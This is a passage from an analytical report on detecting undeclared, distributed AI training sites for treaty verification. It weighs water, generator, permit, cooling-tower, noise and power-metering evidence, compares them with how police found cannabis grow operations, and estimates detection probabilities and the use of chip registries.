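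They also give no false-alarm rate. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of US commercial buildings, it would produce about 59,000 false alarms. A better test would include several hundred known sites between 0.1 and 10 MW among many thousands of ordinary buildings with similar cooling.

Another recent method, described in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), tries to separate AI data centers from others by ranking facilities on power capacity, rack density, type of cooling, PUE and size. The researchers had few confirmed AI sites and could not assume that all other data centers did no AI work, so they trained the model on both confirmed and unlabelled sites. They present the result as a screen for likely candidates instead of a firm classification. The method relies on public disclosures about each facility, so a verifier could use it to rank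 declared data centers but not to find undeclared ones.

### Water use

Cooling towers leave a record at the water company. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.45 megajoules of heat. A site that releases 1 MW gives off 86,400 megajoules a day, so

water evaporated per day = 86,400 / 2.45 ≈ 35,000 kg, or 35 m³

A 100 kW site would evaporate a tenth of that. These figures assume that all the heat leaves by evaporation, but some of it warms the passing air directly, so slightly less water evaporates.

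The site also has to drain and replace some of its water from time to time, because evaporation leaves behind minerals that would otherwise clog the equipment. If the operator lets minerals reach c times their original concentration, the site drains 1/(c − 1) as much water as it evaporates. With c = 4, total use is a third higher than evaporation alone. The comparisons in the next table use rough, typical American figures, and individual businesses vary widely.

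| Heat released | Evaporated per day | Total with drainage | Ordinary customers with similar use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | 3.5 m³ | 4.7 m³ | four homes |
| 0.4 MW | 14 m³ | 19 m³ | a busy restaurant or a car wash |
| 1 MW | 35 m³ | 47 m³ | a hotel with about 100 rooms |
| 10 MW | 350 m³ | 470 m³ | three or four mid-size hospitals |

The amount of water used would therefore stand out at 10 MW but not at the smaller sizes. The timing of the use might be more revealing. A restaurant uses little water at four in the morning, while a cooling tower at a 0.4 MW training site would take in an average of 13 litres a minute day and night. Many water companies with smart meters look for flow that never stops because it usually means a leak. A steady training load could trigger an alert at the water company even if the electricity company's billing software doesn't flag it.

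Sewer charges are another clue. Most of a hotel's water goes down the drain, but three-quarters of the cooling tower's water evaporates when c is 4. Some American utilities reduce the sewer bill for customers who can prove how much water they evaporate, usually with a separate meter. If a site has applied for this discount, the utility has a direct measurement of its evaporation, which a verifier could use to estimate its heat.

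Dividing a training run among sites or extending it over a longer period does not reduce its total water use, just as it does not reduce its total electricity use. If every site used cooling towers, the 100-day run in the worked example would evaporate about 140,000 m³ of water, or around 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour.

Most small sites probably use little water for cooling. Air-cooled chillers, packaged units and dry coolers transfer their heat to the air without evaporating water. If the site has an indoor water loop, the operator fills it once and tops it up occasionally. The manufacturers' designs for 1 MW that Koopmanschap and Barten examined have no cooling towers, and the 100 kW container doesn't need one. Water records are therefore most useful for sites near 10 MW, which a verifier can often find from photographs anyway. A low water bill at a smaller site is normal and isn't evidence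 against training.

Air removes heat less efficiently than evaporating water does, so Epoch AI notes that air-cooled sites tend to have a higher peak PUE. A dry-cooled site draws more electricity on hot days and needs more coil area and fans outdoors.

### Backup generators

Data centers normally have backup diesel generators. In satellite images, these are narrow rectangles in evenly spaced rows beside the building, without the fans that mark cooling equipment. Epoch AI checks its cooling estimates against the number and rating of the generators, because operators often install enough backup to cover a site's peak load.

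Breathe Project, an environmental group, reports that Virginia had permitted more than 10,500 data center generators by the end of 2025, with a total capacity of 27 GW. They average about 2.6 MW each, so a 10 MW site would need four, plus any spares. A 0.4 MW site would need only one much smaller generator. EIA's survey found engine generators at 580,000 American commercial buildings, or about one in ten.

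A site without backup generators may still be training a model, because a training run can resume from its last checkpoint after a power cut. Epoch AI finds that backup capacity is sometimes well below peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers.

Standby generators also rarely run. OPB's *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (2026) puts their running time for routine maintenance in Oregon at about 12 hours a year. At that rate, a thermal image taken at a random moment would have about a 0.14% chance of showing a particular generator running.

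Generators that supply a site's everyday power are much easier to detect. In August 2026, journalists flew a thermal drone over DataOne's partly finished AI data center in Vineland, New Jersey. According to Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'*, they found it running on more than 60 gas-powered generators, each the size of a tractor-trailer, for which it had no permits. Permit records alone would not have revealed the generators, but they were so large that a passer-by could hardly have missed them.

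### Permits for engines

A verifier can get addresses, owners and engine ratings from air-quality permits, without any images. Many governments require these permits for engines because engines emit nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and soot. In 2025, *Business Insider* collected diesel-generator permits from every American state and traced the applicants to their parent companies. *American Data Centers* (2025) describes the resulting dataset of 1,240 sites. This is about 40% of the more than 3,000 data centers operating in the United States in early 2026, although the two counts may use different definitions of a data center.

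Ownership information in generator permits can link the sites of one training run, as it can in grid applications, but not if a site has no generator or has one too small to need a permit.

The size limits vary widely. The EU's rules for medium-sized combustion plants start at 1 MW of fuel input, or about 400 kW of electricity from a 40%-efficient engine, and authorities there must keep a public register of the plants. The air-quality agency for the Los Angeles area generally requires permits for engines above 50 horsepower (37 kW).

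| Site with one full set of generators | EU register, from about 400 kW electric | Los Angeles permit, from 37 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | yes | yes |
| 1 MW | yes | yes |
| 0.4 MW | borderline | yes |
| 100 kW | no | yes |

A low limit gives the verifier more complete records but also more entries unrelated to AI training, because the Los Angeles rule covers emergency generators at ordinary offices and hospitals too.

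The type of permit a site holds can be misleading. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* reports that at least 38 Texas data centers have received minor permits since 2024. A person interviewed for the article said regulators had designed the relevant permit for one to three backup generators, but Stargate Abilene has such permits for 10 gas turbines and 62 diesel generators. A verifier should therefore go by the number and rating of the engines, not the permit category.

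### Registers of cooling towers

Public health agencies already look for cooling towers because warm water in a badly maintained tower can spread the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. New York City and Britain require owners to register towers of any size. A 100 kW site there would have to register an evaporative tower but not packaged air conditioning.

Registers of cooling towers have gaps, even though the towers can affect public health, so a verifier can't assume that a city's list is complete. Investigators traced a 2025 outbreak of Legionnaires' disease in Central Harlem, with 118 confirmed cases and seven deaths, to two cooling-tower systems on the same block. One of the two was not regulated, according to CIDRAP's *Outbreak of Legionnaires’ disease associated with cooling tower systems in Central Harlem*.

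Health officials therefore also do their own searches for towers. *Large Community Outbreak of Legionnaires Disease Potentially Associated with a Cooling Tower* describes how investigators in Napa County, California, searched a one-mile radius in 2022. They found seven cooling towers using aerial images, visits, and telephone calls to businesses and maintenance companies. Similar calls would be useful in a search for AI sites, because technicians know which machines they service and what those machines cool.

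Software now does much of the work of spotting cooling towers in images taken from above. Wong, Segura and colleagues trained a model to do this in *Automated cooling tower detection through deep learning for Legionnaires’ disease outbreak investigations*. According to CDC's *AI's Role in Stopping Legionnaires' Disease*, the resulting tool, TowerScout, cuts the time needed to identify towers from four hours to five minutes. Utah's mapping agency, UGRC (2023), applied it to aerial images of the state, and staff checked the detections by hand.

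A verifier could use the same approach to find towers that are too large for their buildings. It would miss sites that use packaged units, and a version trained to find those would flag millions of ordinary roofs. Even so, visible equipment can help identify a building when combined with other facts about it. EIA left cooling towers out of the public records from its building survey to prevent individual buildings from being identified.

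### Noise and vibration

Fans and compressors make a steady noise that a microphone can pick up from outside the property. A typical air-cooled chiller for a 0.4 MW site might produce 67 decibels at a distance of 10 metres. Over open ground, the level falls by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so it would drop to 40 decibels, the level of a quiet residential night, at about 220 metres. On a busy street with a background level of 55 decibels, it would match the background at about 40 metres.

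If the noise grows in proportion to the cooling load, the distance at which a site is audible grows with the square root of its power. A 10 MW site would be audible about 1.1 km away, five times as far as a 0.4 MW site. The area within earshot grows with the square of that distance, so it is proportional to power. In this simple model, dividing a run among 100 sites leaves the total area within earshot unchanged as long as the areas do not overlap.

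Dividing training among many small sites need not reduce the number of neighbours who could complain, but each would hear something ordinary. The most useful complaints would be about constant noise on cold nights, when most air conditioners are off. Supermarket refrigeration also runs then, so these complaints would still need checking.

Koopmanschap and Barten classify sound, vibration and electromagnetic emissions as ways to confirm a suspected site rather than search for one, because someone has to place the sensors near the building. They see the greatest value in vibration sensors at suspected underground sites, where the equipment is hidden from cameras.

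## How police found indoor cannabis farms by power use and heat

For more than thirty years, police have used electricity records, meters on local lines and thermal cameras to find indoor cannabis farms in ordinary buildings. Growers replace sunlight with powerful lamps, so a farm, like an AI training site, draws far more electricity than most buildings of its size, and nearly all of it becomes heat. Court cases and city reports have made some results of these searches public.

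### How much power a grow room draws

A traditional sodium lamp for growing cannabis draws about 1,000 watts, and the device that regulates its current draws another 100. Fans, pumps and dehumidifiers bring the total to roughly 1.4 kW per lamp. A room with four lamps draws about 5.6 kW while they are on, and a room with ten draws 14 kW. Growers light mature plants for 12 hours a day, so the daily average is half as much. *Eliminating Residential Marijuana Grow Operations*, a 2005 report by Garis, the fire chief of Surrey, near Vancouver, puts a farm's electricity use at two to five times that of a typical home, which fits these estimates.

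The next table compares cannabis farms to AI equipment. The cutoff is 93 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, which British Columbia used to identify homes with suspiciously high consumption.

| Load | Average draw | Use per day | Multiple of the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical home in British Columbia | 1.3 kW | 31 kWh | 0.3 |
| Four-lamp farm | 2.8 kW | 67 kWh | 0.7 |
| British Columbia's cutoff | 3.9 kW | 93 kWh | 1 |
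| Ten-lamp farm | 7 kW | 168 kWh | 1.8 |
| Server with eight H100s, without cooling | 7.8 kW | 187 kWh | 2 |
| Rack of 72 Grace Blackwell chips, without cooling | 132 kW | 3,200 kWh | 34 |
| One site in the worked example | 400 kW | 9,600 kWh | 103 |

An eight-chip server uses slightly more electricity than a ten-lamp farm, and a rack of Grace Blackwell chips uses as much as 19 such farms. Either would stand out on a household account. But the cutoff applied only to homes, and a 0.4 MW site would almost certainly have a commercial account.

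A cannabis farm's lamps switch on and off at the same times every day, and a room on a 12-hour schedule has a load factor of about 0.5. An AI training site runs day and night, with a load factor of about 0.95.

### Checking the records of a suspect

In the simplest approach, police received a tip about an address and asked the utility how much electricity was used there. In *R. v. Plant*, which reached Canada's Supreme Court in 1993, Calgary police followed up an anonymous tip about a house by checking the utility's records through a computer terminal. They found that the house used four times as much electricity as comparable homes.

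Surrey tried a more systematic version for 90 days in the spring of 2005. According to Garis, a team of police officers, firefighters and electrical inspectors worked through 420 tips, most of them old or too weak to support a criminal case. The team drove past the houses and noted their size, age and other possible reasons for high power use, such as a swimming pool. The police officers on the team then asked the utility, BC Hydro, for the electricity records.

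The team went on to deal with 126 homes and found reason to act at 119 (94%). It cut off the power at 78 and ordered repairs at 11. At the other 30 it identified bypasses, wires that carry electricity around the meter. There were legitimate reasons for the high electricity use at the remaining seven homes.

That success rate applies to homes that had already attracted a tip and still looked suspicious after further checks, so it doesn't measure how well high consumption alone identifies a farm. Some of the 294 tips that led to no action may also have concerned real farms. In 2004, police dismantled 257 farms in Surrey, about 13% of the 2,000 they believed the city had.

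### Lists of every home above a cutoff

In 2006 British Columbia began to let local governments see which homes used the most electricity, whether or not anyone suspected the occupants. The regulation, as reproduced by BC Publications, set the cutoff at an average of 93 kWh a day over one billing cycle, equivalent to a constant load of 3.9 kW. Because this average doesn't show when lamps switched on and off, the list couldn't indicate what a home used the electricity for.

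Electricity Forum's *High power rates can mean potential grow-ops* reports that 3,986 homes in the city of Nanaimo exceeded the cutoff in a single month of May. That was about 12% of the 33,525 occupied homes counted there in the 2006 census. The article lists air conditioners, swimming pools and large houses as innocent causes of high power use.

A rough calculation shows that few of these homes can have contained a farm. Garis cites a police estimate of 20,000 farms in British Columbia and a lower estimate of 7,000 to 17,550 from the Fraser Institute, a think tank. The province had about 1.6 million homes. If farms were spread evenly among them, Nanaimo had about 140 to 410. Even if every farm exceeded the cutoff, 90 to 96% of the homes on the list had no farm.

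Electricity Forum's *Innocent ratepayers caught in grow-op war* reports that municipalities charged even homeowners with no link to illegal drugs for inspections. Ten municipalities around Vancouver ran inspection programs based on BC Hydro's figures. One owner in Mission received a $5,200 bill after a 15-minute inspection.

About 1,000 homes in Surrey were subject to inspection, and Electricity Forum's *NPD moves ahead with grow op bylaw* reports that police needed a warrant to enter only four times. This is weak evidence that occupants cooperated willingly, because in the 2005 trial the team shut off the power to homes whose occupants refused an inspection. In *Arkinstall v. Surrey* (2010), British Columbia's Court of Appeal required inspectors to get a warrant before entering a home without consent.

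### Sacramento's search for lighting schedules

Sacramento's police also asked for lists, but the city's public utility, SMUD, narrowed them by looking at when customers used electricity. According to the City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025), a civilian police employee asked SMUD about every three months for the customers in certain zip codes who had used at least 2,800 kWh in the previous month. Over 30 days, that is 93 kWh a day, the same cutoff as in British Columbia.

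The employee removed addresses outside the city and sent the list back. SMUD then searched the remaining customers' readings for a cycle of 12 or 18 hours, because growers give young plants 18 hours of light a day and mature plants 12. In October 2023 this second step cut the list from 4,800 customers to four. Three lists in 2024 had nine, six and nine names.

Even if all four customers were innocent, SMUD wrongly flagged only 0.08% of the 4,800. In the earlier example, with 100 training sites among 100,000 customers, a verifier would need about the same false-alarm rate for half of its visits to find a site. SMUD could reach this rate with hourly readings because few households switch a large load on and off at the same times every day. No one has shown a comparable rate for steady loads, which many ordinary businesses have. We also can't tell from the short lists how many farms SMUD overlooked.

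The City of Sacramento says that 97% of 575 search warrants that grew out of SMUD's data from 2018 to 2023 led police to a cannabis farm. But elsewhere the same filing gives nearly 97% as the share of cannabis investigations that began with SMUD's data, so the City may have described one statistic in two ways. Even if the first version is correct, it measures the success of the warrants rather than the lists, because police sent a warning letter to most customers who had used less than 8,000 kWh, and asked a judge for a warrant only after looking at the house and finding other evidence.

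EFF, a digital rights group that sued SMUD and the City on behalf of residents, describes a much larger operation than the City does, with more than 33,000 tips to police over a decade. That total may include names from the long lists that SMUD had not yet checked for lighting schedules, which would explain much of the gap.

One of the residents was Alfonso Nguyen, who uses more electricity than average because of a spinal injury. In EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD et al*, Nguyen describes two visits from sheriff's deputies. During the second, they said that SMUD had reported high consumption, accused him of growing cannabis, which he was not, and threatened to arrest him. EFF also alleges that a police official removed non-Asian names from one list before passing it on, and that owners of Asian descent received more than 85% of the city's fines for home cultivation. SMUD's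 *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025) denies that the utility edited lists to leave only Asian-sounding names. A verifier would face the same risk of bias with any list too long to investigate in full, because someone has to choose whom to visit first.

### Efficient lamps and falling cutoffs

Sacramento had to lower its cutoff repeatedly. EFF reports that it fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023, and the City dates the last change to 2022. The City says it lowered the cutoff because growers had begun to use more efficient equipment.

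LED lamps use roughly 40% less electricity than sodium lamps for the same amount of light. A six-lamp room on a 12-hour schedule averages about 4.2 kW with sodium lamps, just above the final cutoff. LEDs giving the same light reduce the average to about 2.9 kW, well below the cutoff.

Each reduction brought more ordinary homes onto the list. SMUD's analysts acknowledged that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could explain such consumption, and one analyst had used 3,500 kWh in the previous month. Farm loads have fallen while electric cars and electric heating have raised household loads further, so the gap between them has narrowed.

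A verifier of AI training would face the same problem much sooner. Sacramento's cutoff fell by a factor of 2.5 in about eight years. If computing per watt improves 1.4-fold a year, a power threshold for a fixed amount of computation has to fall by a factor of about 15 in the same period.

### Meters on local lines

Records from a customer's meter understate power use if the customer bypasses it. Garis cites a study of British Columbia's farms from 1997 to 2003 in which an average of 20% of confirmed cases involved stolen electricity. Utilities can still measure the building's power use by placing a second meter on the line outside.

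Canada's Supreme Court considered this method in *R. v. Gomboc* (2010). Calgary police had noticed signs of a cannabis farm at a house and asked the utility to attach a recorder to its supply line. Over about five days, the recorder showed a daily cycle of power use typical of grow lamps. The police used the recording and their own observations to get a search warrant, and they found a farm.

Dutch grid operators take similar measurements further up the line. Growers there commonly bypass the meter, so the operators have a financial reason to look for them. They attach recorders to the low-voltage cable that supplies a street and look for a sudden rise in load that recurs at the same hour each day. Police can combine the result with an anonymous tip or other evidence to justify entering a building.

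The method works because the cable serves few customers. An average Dutch home draws about 0.3 kW, so 40 homes draw about 12 kW. A ten-lamp farm more than doubles that load when its lamps come on. On a feeder carrying 8 MW, the same farm would add less than 0.2%. A recorder on the street cable doesn't show which of the 40 homes contains the farm, so the operator needs another measurement closer to the buildings.

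An AI server would raise the cable's lowest load at night but would not produce the daily jump. One server with eight H100s could roughly double the night load of 40 Dutch homes. A 100 kW site would first need a larger connection. On a commercial street with a supermarket and a cold store, the night load is already high, so a recorder would reveal much less.

### Thermal cameras in the street and from the air

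The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) concerns a home in a three-unit building in Florence, Oregon. Federal agents suspected the occupant, Danny Kyllo, of growing cannabis and pointed a thermal camera at the building from across the street. PastPaperHero's study guide *Kyllo v. United States, 533 U.S. 27 (2001)* gives the time as about 3:20 a.m. on January 16, 1992, when darkness and cold air made escaping heat easy to see.

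According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the garage roof and one side wall were hot compared with the rest of the home and much warmer than the neighbouring units. The agents obtained a warrant based on informants' tips, electricity records and the scan, and they found a cannabis farm. Because they also relied on the tips and records, the case doesn't show whether the camera alone would have been enough to find it.

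Canadian police used a thermal camera on an aircraft in the investigation behind *R. v. Tessling* (2004). Two informants had accused the property's owner, but the electricity records looked normal and officers watching the property saw nothing suspicious. The camera showed unusual heat, and the police then obtained a warrant and found a large amount of cannabis. The Supreme Court accepted that the camera could not distinguish between heat sources, so a sauna or a pottery kiln might look the same as a lamp.

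Whether a thermal camera could detect a farm depended heavily on the building. Heat from inside warms a well-insulated roof by only a few tenths of a degree, which ordinary differences between neighbouring roofs can easily hide. An uninsulated garage roof lets through far more heat. In a light wind, with the room below 25 °C warmer than the outside air, it would be about 3 °C warmer than a similar roof over an unheated room. Sunshine, rain and stronger wind reduce this difference.

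LED lamps also made farms cooler. A ten-lamp room gives off about 14 kW of heat with sodium lamps and a little under 10 kW with LEDs. Because the heat comes from the same electricity that the meter records, efficient lamps weakened both kinds of evidence.

Court cases are a poor source for false-alarm rates because most begin with a search that found something. If a camera showed a warm roof and police found only a badly insulated attic, there would be no defendant to challenge the scan. A verifier would need records of every flight and what inspectors found afterwards.

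### What the courts allowed

Courts in Canada and the United States have reached different conclusions about nearly the same methods.

| Case | What officials used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Plant* (Canada, 1993) | a suspect's electricity totals | police needed no warrant for the records |
| *Kyllo* (United States, 2001) | thermal camera in the street | a search, which normally requires a warrant |
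| *Tessling* (Canada, 2004) | thermal camera on an aircraft | police needed no warrant |
| *Gomboc* (Canada, 2010) | recorder on the supply line | police needed no warrant for the recorder |
| *Naperville* (United States, 2018) | smart meters with 15-minute readings | a search, but a reasonable one |
| Sacramento (California, 2026) | lists of high users by zip code | the utility broke a state privacy law |

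The Canadian judges asked how much the evidence revealed about private life. In *Plant* they found that electricity totals revealed little about a person's intimate choices, and in *Tessling* they reached much the same conclusion about a crude heat image. *Gomboc* was a closer case because a recorder shows when people use electricity as well as how much. Seven of nine judges accepted the evidence, but three of the seven relied on a regulation that let the utility share data with police unless the customer objected.

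In *Kyllo*, the US Supreme Court gave special protection to the home. It ruled, by five votes to four, that police conduct a search when they use a device that is not in general public use to learn details of a home that they could otherwise learn only by going inside. This protection may weaken as such devices become more common. People can now buy small thermal cameras for their phones. It is also unclear how a court would treat the sharper satellite images that companies sell.

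The Seventh Circuit applied this reasoning to electricity data in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). Naperville, Illinois, recorded every home's electricity use at 15-minute intervals and kept the readings for up to three years, and residents could not opt out. The court, as quoted by Reason, found the data "at least as rich" as the heat scan in *Kyllo*. According to Justia's summary, the court held that collecting the readings was a search, but that the city's interest in the program outweighed the residents' reduced privacy interest.

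Utility Dive notes that the court tied its decision to several circumstances, including the 15-minute interval between readings. The judges added that they might decide differently if police could get the data more easily. To record the fast cycle of AI training, a meter must take at least two readings a second, or 1,800 in the time that Naperville's meters took one. A program to install such meters in homes therefore could not rely on the *Naperville* ruling.

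The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) found that SMUD had violated its duty of confidentiality under state law by answering regular police requests for customer data covering whole zip codes. The police made the requests on a form that SMUD had drafted, with the words "ongoing investigation" already printed on it. The court ordered SMUD to stop supplying such data unless an investigation was actually ongoing. According to EFF, the judge reasoned that police are not conducting an investigation when they regularly request customers' data without any report or other evidence of a crime. The court rejected the constitutional claim and all claims against the City.

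A search of all commercial accounts for possible AI sites would look very similar, because it would also begin without a suspect. The trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows that a verifier could not assume utilities are free to help. A government that joined a treaty on AI training would probably have to pass a law that permits the search and specifies who may see the data.

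Businesses have less protection than homes. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed environmental officials to photograph an industrial plant from an aircraft without a warrant. *Kyllo* therefore offers limited protection to a training site in a warehouse, though it could protect one in a garage attached to a house. None of these rulings prevents another country from photographing either building from orbit.

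### Differences between cannabis farms and AI sites

Farms often attracted attention before anyone checked their electricity use, because they smelled, their windows collected moisture, and strangers came and went at odd hours. Garis reports that a home with a farm was 24 times as likely to catch fire as a typical home, because growers overloaded the wiring. Every address in Surrey's trial came from a tip, and almost a quarter of the 126 homes had a meter bypass. A training site that pays its bills and has safe wiring gives neighbours and utility staff much less to report. Tips about it would most likely come from employees, suppliers and technicians.

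Unusual power use is also easier to spot among homes than among businesses. A farm that draws 4 kW uses three times as much electricity as a typical home, while a 100 kW training site uses less than many supermarkets. A single cutoff for all commercial customers would therefore flag ordinary shops, hotels and cold stores. The verifier could instead compare each customer with others of the same type and floor area, as Surrey's team did informally when it noted the size of a house. A 10,000-square-foot shop averages about 17 kW, so an additional 100 kW would raise its consumption about sevenfold, but the same comparison would reveal little at a large hospital.

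Cannabis farms and AI training sites differ most in the timing of their power use. Sacramento reduced 4,800 names to four because growing cannabis requires a light schedule that hardly any other household load follows. Hourly data from a training site would show no such schedule, and the filter used by SMUD, the city's electric utility, would have discarded the site because its load never switches off. A filter for steady loads would keep the training site, but also many ordinary businesses.

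## Combining weak evidence from many sites

A steady load, a chiller too large for its building or a condenser that is warm before dawn rarely identifies a small training site on its own. A verifier can learn more by combining several such clues about one address, or faint clues about each of a hundred addresses. Combining them helps less if the clues tend to be wrong for the same reasons.

### How each method does at each size

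Koopmanschap and Barten rated four ways of finding undeclared AI sites of four sizes. The table gives their ratings for sites whose owners don't try to hide them. Information gathering covers permits, sales records, company documents, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents (about 100 MW) | 10,000 (10 MW) | 1,000 (1 MW) | 100 (100 kW) | What the verifier needs |
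|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | works | works | fails | fails | no one's permission |
| Aircraft | works | works | partly works | fails | access to the airspace |
| Power monitoring | works | partly works | partly works | fails | the utilities' cooperation |
| Information gathering | works | works | partly works | partly works | depends on the source |

Most of these ratings measure identification, so power monitoring fails at 100 kW even though a meter registers the load. Aircraft do better than satellites at 1 MW because they can take sharper pictures and view a building from the side.

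Sites that aren't deliberately hidden are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and detection becomes much less likely below that. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would escape detection, though they think this would be difficult at the upper end.

The 10,000 figure still rests on a single open analysis, the satellite classifier described earlier. That analysis is enough to show that detection at 10 MW is possible, but it doesn't establish the smallest site that a more determined search could find.

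*Is a pause enforceable?*, a short summary of the same work, suggests that an agreement is enforceable as long as a training run needs more than roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. That follows only if the run has to take place at one site. The worked example needs about 29,000 H100s, but each of its 100 sites has only 290. That falls between the table's 100 and 1,000 columns, where no method is rated better than "partly works."

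### The chance of finding at least one site

A run with many sites gives the verifier many chances. Suppose that the verifier has a probability p of finding any particular site in a given month, and that finding or missing one site has no effect on the others. Each site escapes with probability 1 − p, and all N of them escape with probability (1 − p)^N. The rest is the verifier's chance of success:

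chance of finding at least one site = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a search has a p = 1% chance of detecting each of N = 100 sites, it misses all of them with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The verifier therefore has about a 63% chance of finding at least one.

If the search continues for K months, the exponent becomes N × K. The next table applies this to 100 sites. The last column is Rahman's estimate of the longest useful run under a treaty.

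| Chance of finding each site per month | 1 month | 100 days | 300 days | 740 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 28% | 63% | 92% |
| 1% | 63% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

No one has measured p for small training sites, so the table shows how the chance builds up but not how large it would be in practice.

The exponent is the number of site-months. A run on 33 sites for 300 days has about as many site-months as a run on 100 sites for 100 days, so if the sites are the same size, the slower run is about as likely to be discovered. A run that uses all 100 sites for 300 days, with fewer chips in each, has three times as many site-months, but each site is harder to find.

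Dividing a run more finely hurts the verifier only if the chance of finding each site falls faster than the site's size. When that monthly chance, p, is small, the verifier finds about N × p of the N sites a month on average. If a developer uses ten times as many sites and each is a tenth as likely to be found, the average stays the same. The ratings for satellites suggest that p falls faster than size below 10 MW. For tips from staff and suppliers, it may fall more slowly, since even a small site needs someone to deliver, install and repair the servers.

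### Why the sites may all escape together

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the method fails independently at each site. The sites in one run probably share a building or container design, a type of cooling equipment and perhaps an installer, so a method that fails on one site is likely to fail on all of them.

Suppose there is an even chance that the verifier's method works on the design at all. If it does, p is 2%, and if it doesn't, p is zero. The average is still 1%, but the chance of finding at least one of 100 sites in a month drops from 63% to 43%, and it never rises above 50%, however long the search lasts. If the method has only one chance in ten of working, with p at 10% when it does, the chance of finding a site is close to its limit of 10% after the first month. In each case the verifier finds one site a month on average, but with a shared design it usually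 finds either several or none.

A simulation by Kimpson and colleagues had a similar result for repeated observations of one site. Their meter test flagged 44% of 200 disguised training runs within an hour, but it still missed 26 after a day (288 five-minute records per run). Watching longer would not have helped for 25 of those 26, because whatever made the run hard to recognise persisted from one record to the next.

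Once inspectors have found one site, a shared design makes the others easier to find. They know what the equipment looks like, who supplied it and how the owner described the load to the utility, and can look for the same things elsewhere, much as Epoch AI's analysts did with Amazon's buildings.

To make the first find more likely, the verifier can use methods that fail for different reasons. For example, whether a satellite can distinguish a certain type of container has little bearing on whether a technician who services one will report it. If two independent methods each have a 50% chance of working on a design, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them works.

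### Matching records about the same building

Independent records can also shorten a list of candidates. In the earlier example, 100 training sites are among 100,000 customers with similar steady loads. Suppose 80% of the training sites received a new or larger grid connection in the past two years, but only 5% of the other customers did. Keeping only the customers with new or larger connections leaves 80 training sites and about 5,000 others.

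Suppose that in the same period, 80% of training sites and 4% of other customers also added cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. If the two features are unrelated, 64 training sites and about 200 other customers remain. Training sites now make up almost a quarter of the list, up from one in a thousand.

The general rule multiplies odds, meaning the ratio of training sites to other customers:

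odds afterwards = odds before × (s₁ / f₁) × (s₂ / f₂)

Here, s is the share of training sites with a feature, and f is the share of other customers with it. In the example, the connection multiplies the odds by 80/5 = 16, and the cooling equipment multiplies them by 80/4 = 20.

The multiplication is valid only if the features are unrelated within each group, and these two probably aren't. Many businesses order a larger connection because they are adding refrigeration or air conditioning. If half of the 5,000 or so innocent customers with new connections had also added such equipment, about 2,500 would remain on the list, and only 2.5% of the list would be training sites. The second record would have multiplied the odds by 1.6 instead of 20. A sales record for AI servers would be far more useful than another sign that a business is expanding.

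Each filter also discards some of the sites the verifier is looking for. In the example, two steps discard 36 of the 100. That is an acceptable loss if the verifier only needs a place to start, but not if it has to certify that no sites remain.

*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, named after anti-money-laundering systems, proposes linking such records automatically. It would combine building permits, new leases, upgrades to cooling and electrical equipment, requests for grid connections, unusual power consumption, water use, job advertisements and satellite images. The resulting network of companies and places could link sites that look unrelated through a common owner or contractor.

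The American sources it lists are mostly too coarse for small sites. For example, the Census Bureau's permit survey counts new housing, and the EIA's online electricity data are largely totals for states and power plants. A verifier would need individual permits and customer accounts from thousands of local offices and utilities. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a more modest use for satellite images, as an independent check on existing lists of data centers, which vary in accuracy and completeness.

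### What one site reveals about the rest

In the worked example, an inspector who finds one site will see 290 chips doing 1% of the work. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that the owners of such a site could deny doing anything prohibited. They might say that the chips answer customers' questions, as many lawful servers of the same type do. The site may even be legal on its own if the rules apply only above a certain size.

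The verifier has to show that the site belongs to a larger training run. The site's stored copy of the model, network connections, purchase records and maintenance contracts could each link it to that run. MIRI expects that an inspection may expose the whole operation, but an operator can make the links between sites hard to trace.

If a found site leads to the others with probability r, the chance of exposing the run is lower than the chance of finding a site:

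chance of exposing the run = 1 − (1 − r × p)^(N × K)

With r = 20%, p = 1% and 100 sites, the chance of finding at least one site with usable records is 18% after a month and 49% after 100 days, compared with 63% and 96% for finding at least one site of any kind. This formula also assumes independence, but if the operator has left no usable records at one site, there may be none at the others.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

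Rahman concludes that a training run could exceed the proposed limits while every site stayed below the proposed reporting sizes, and that power and heat data would seldom identify a run split among sites that small. Rahman considers existing technical countermeasures insufficient, but expects that chip registries, whistleblower programs, inspections and ordinary intelligence work would together make such runs possible to monitor again. In the abstract, Rahman also recommends forensic accounting, which could reveal who paid for the hardware.

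A chip registry records where each AI chip is and who owns it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that a verifier should track chips this way instead of relying on a search for data centers, partly because small sites are hard to find even when together they hold enough chips for a leading training run. A state may also already have suitable buildings with enough power.

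They add that a rule about buildings would cover too much. A requirement to declare every data center above 5 MW would include those running a government's classified networks, which few states would open to foreign inspectors. Most of the other data centers would have no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to computing other than AI. That share has probably fallen since, but inspectors would still spend much of their time at sites without AI chips.

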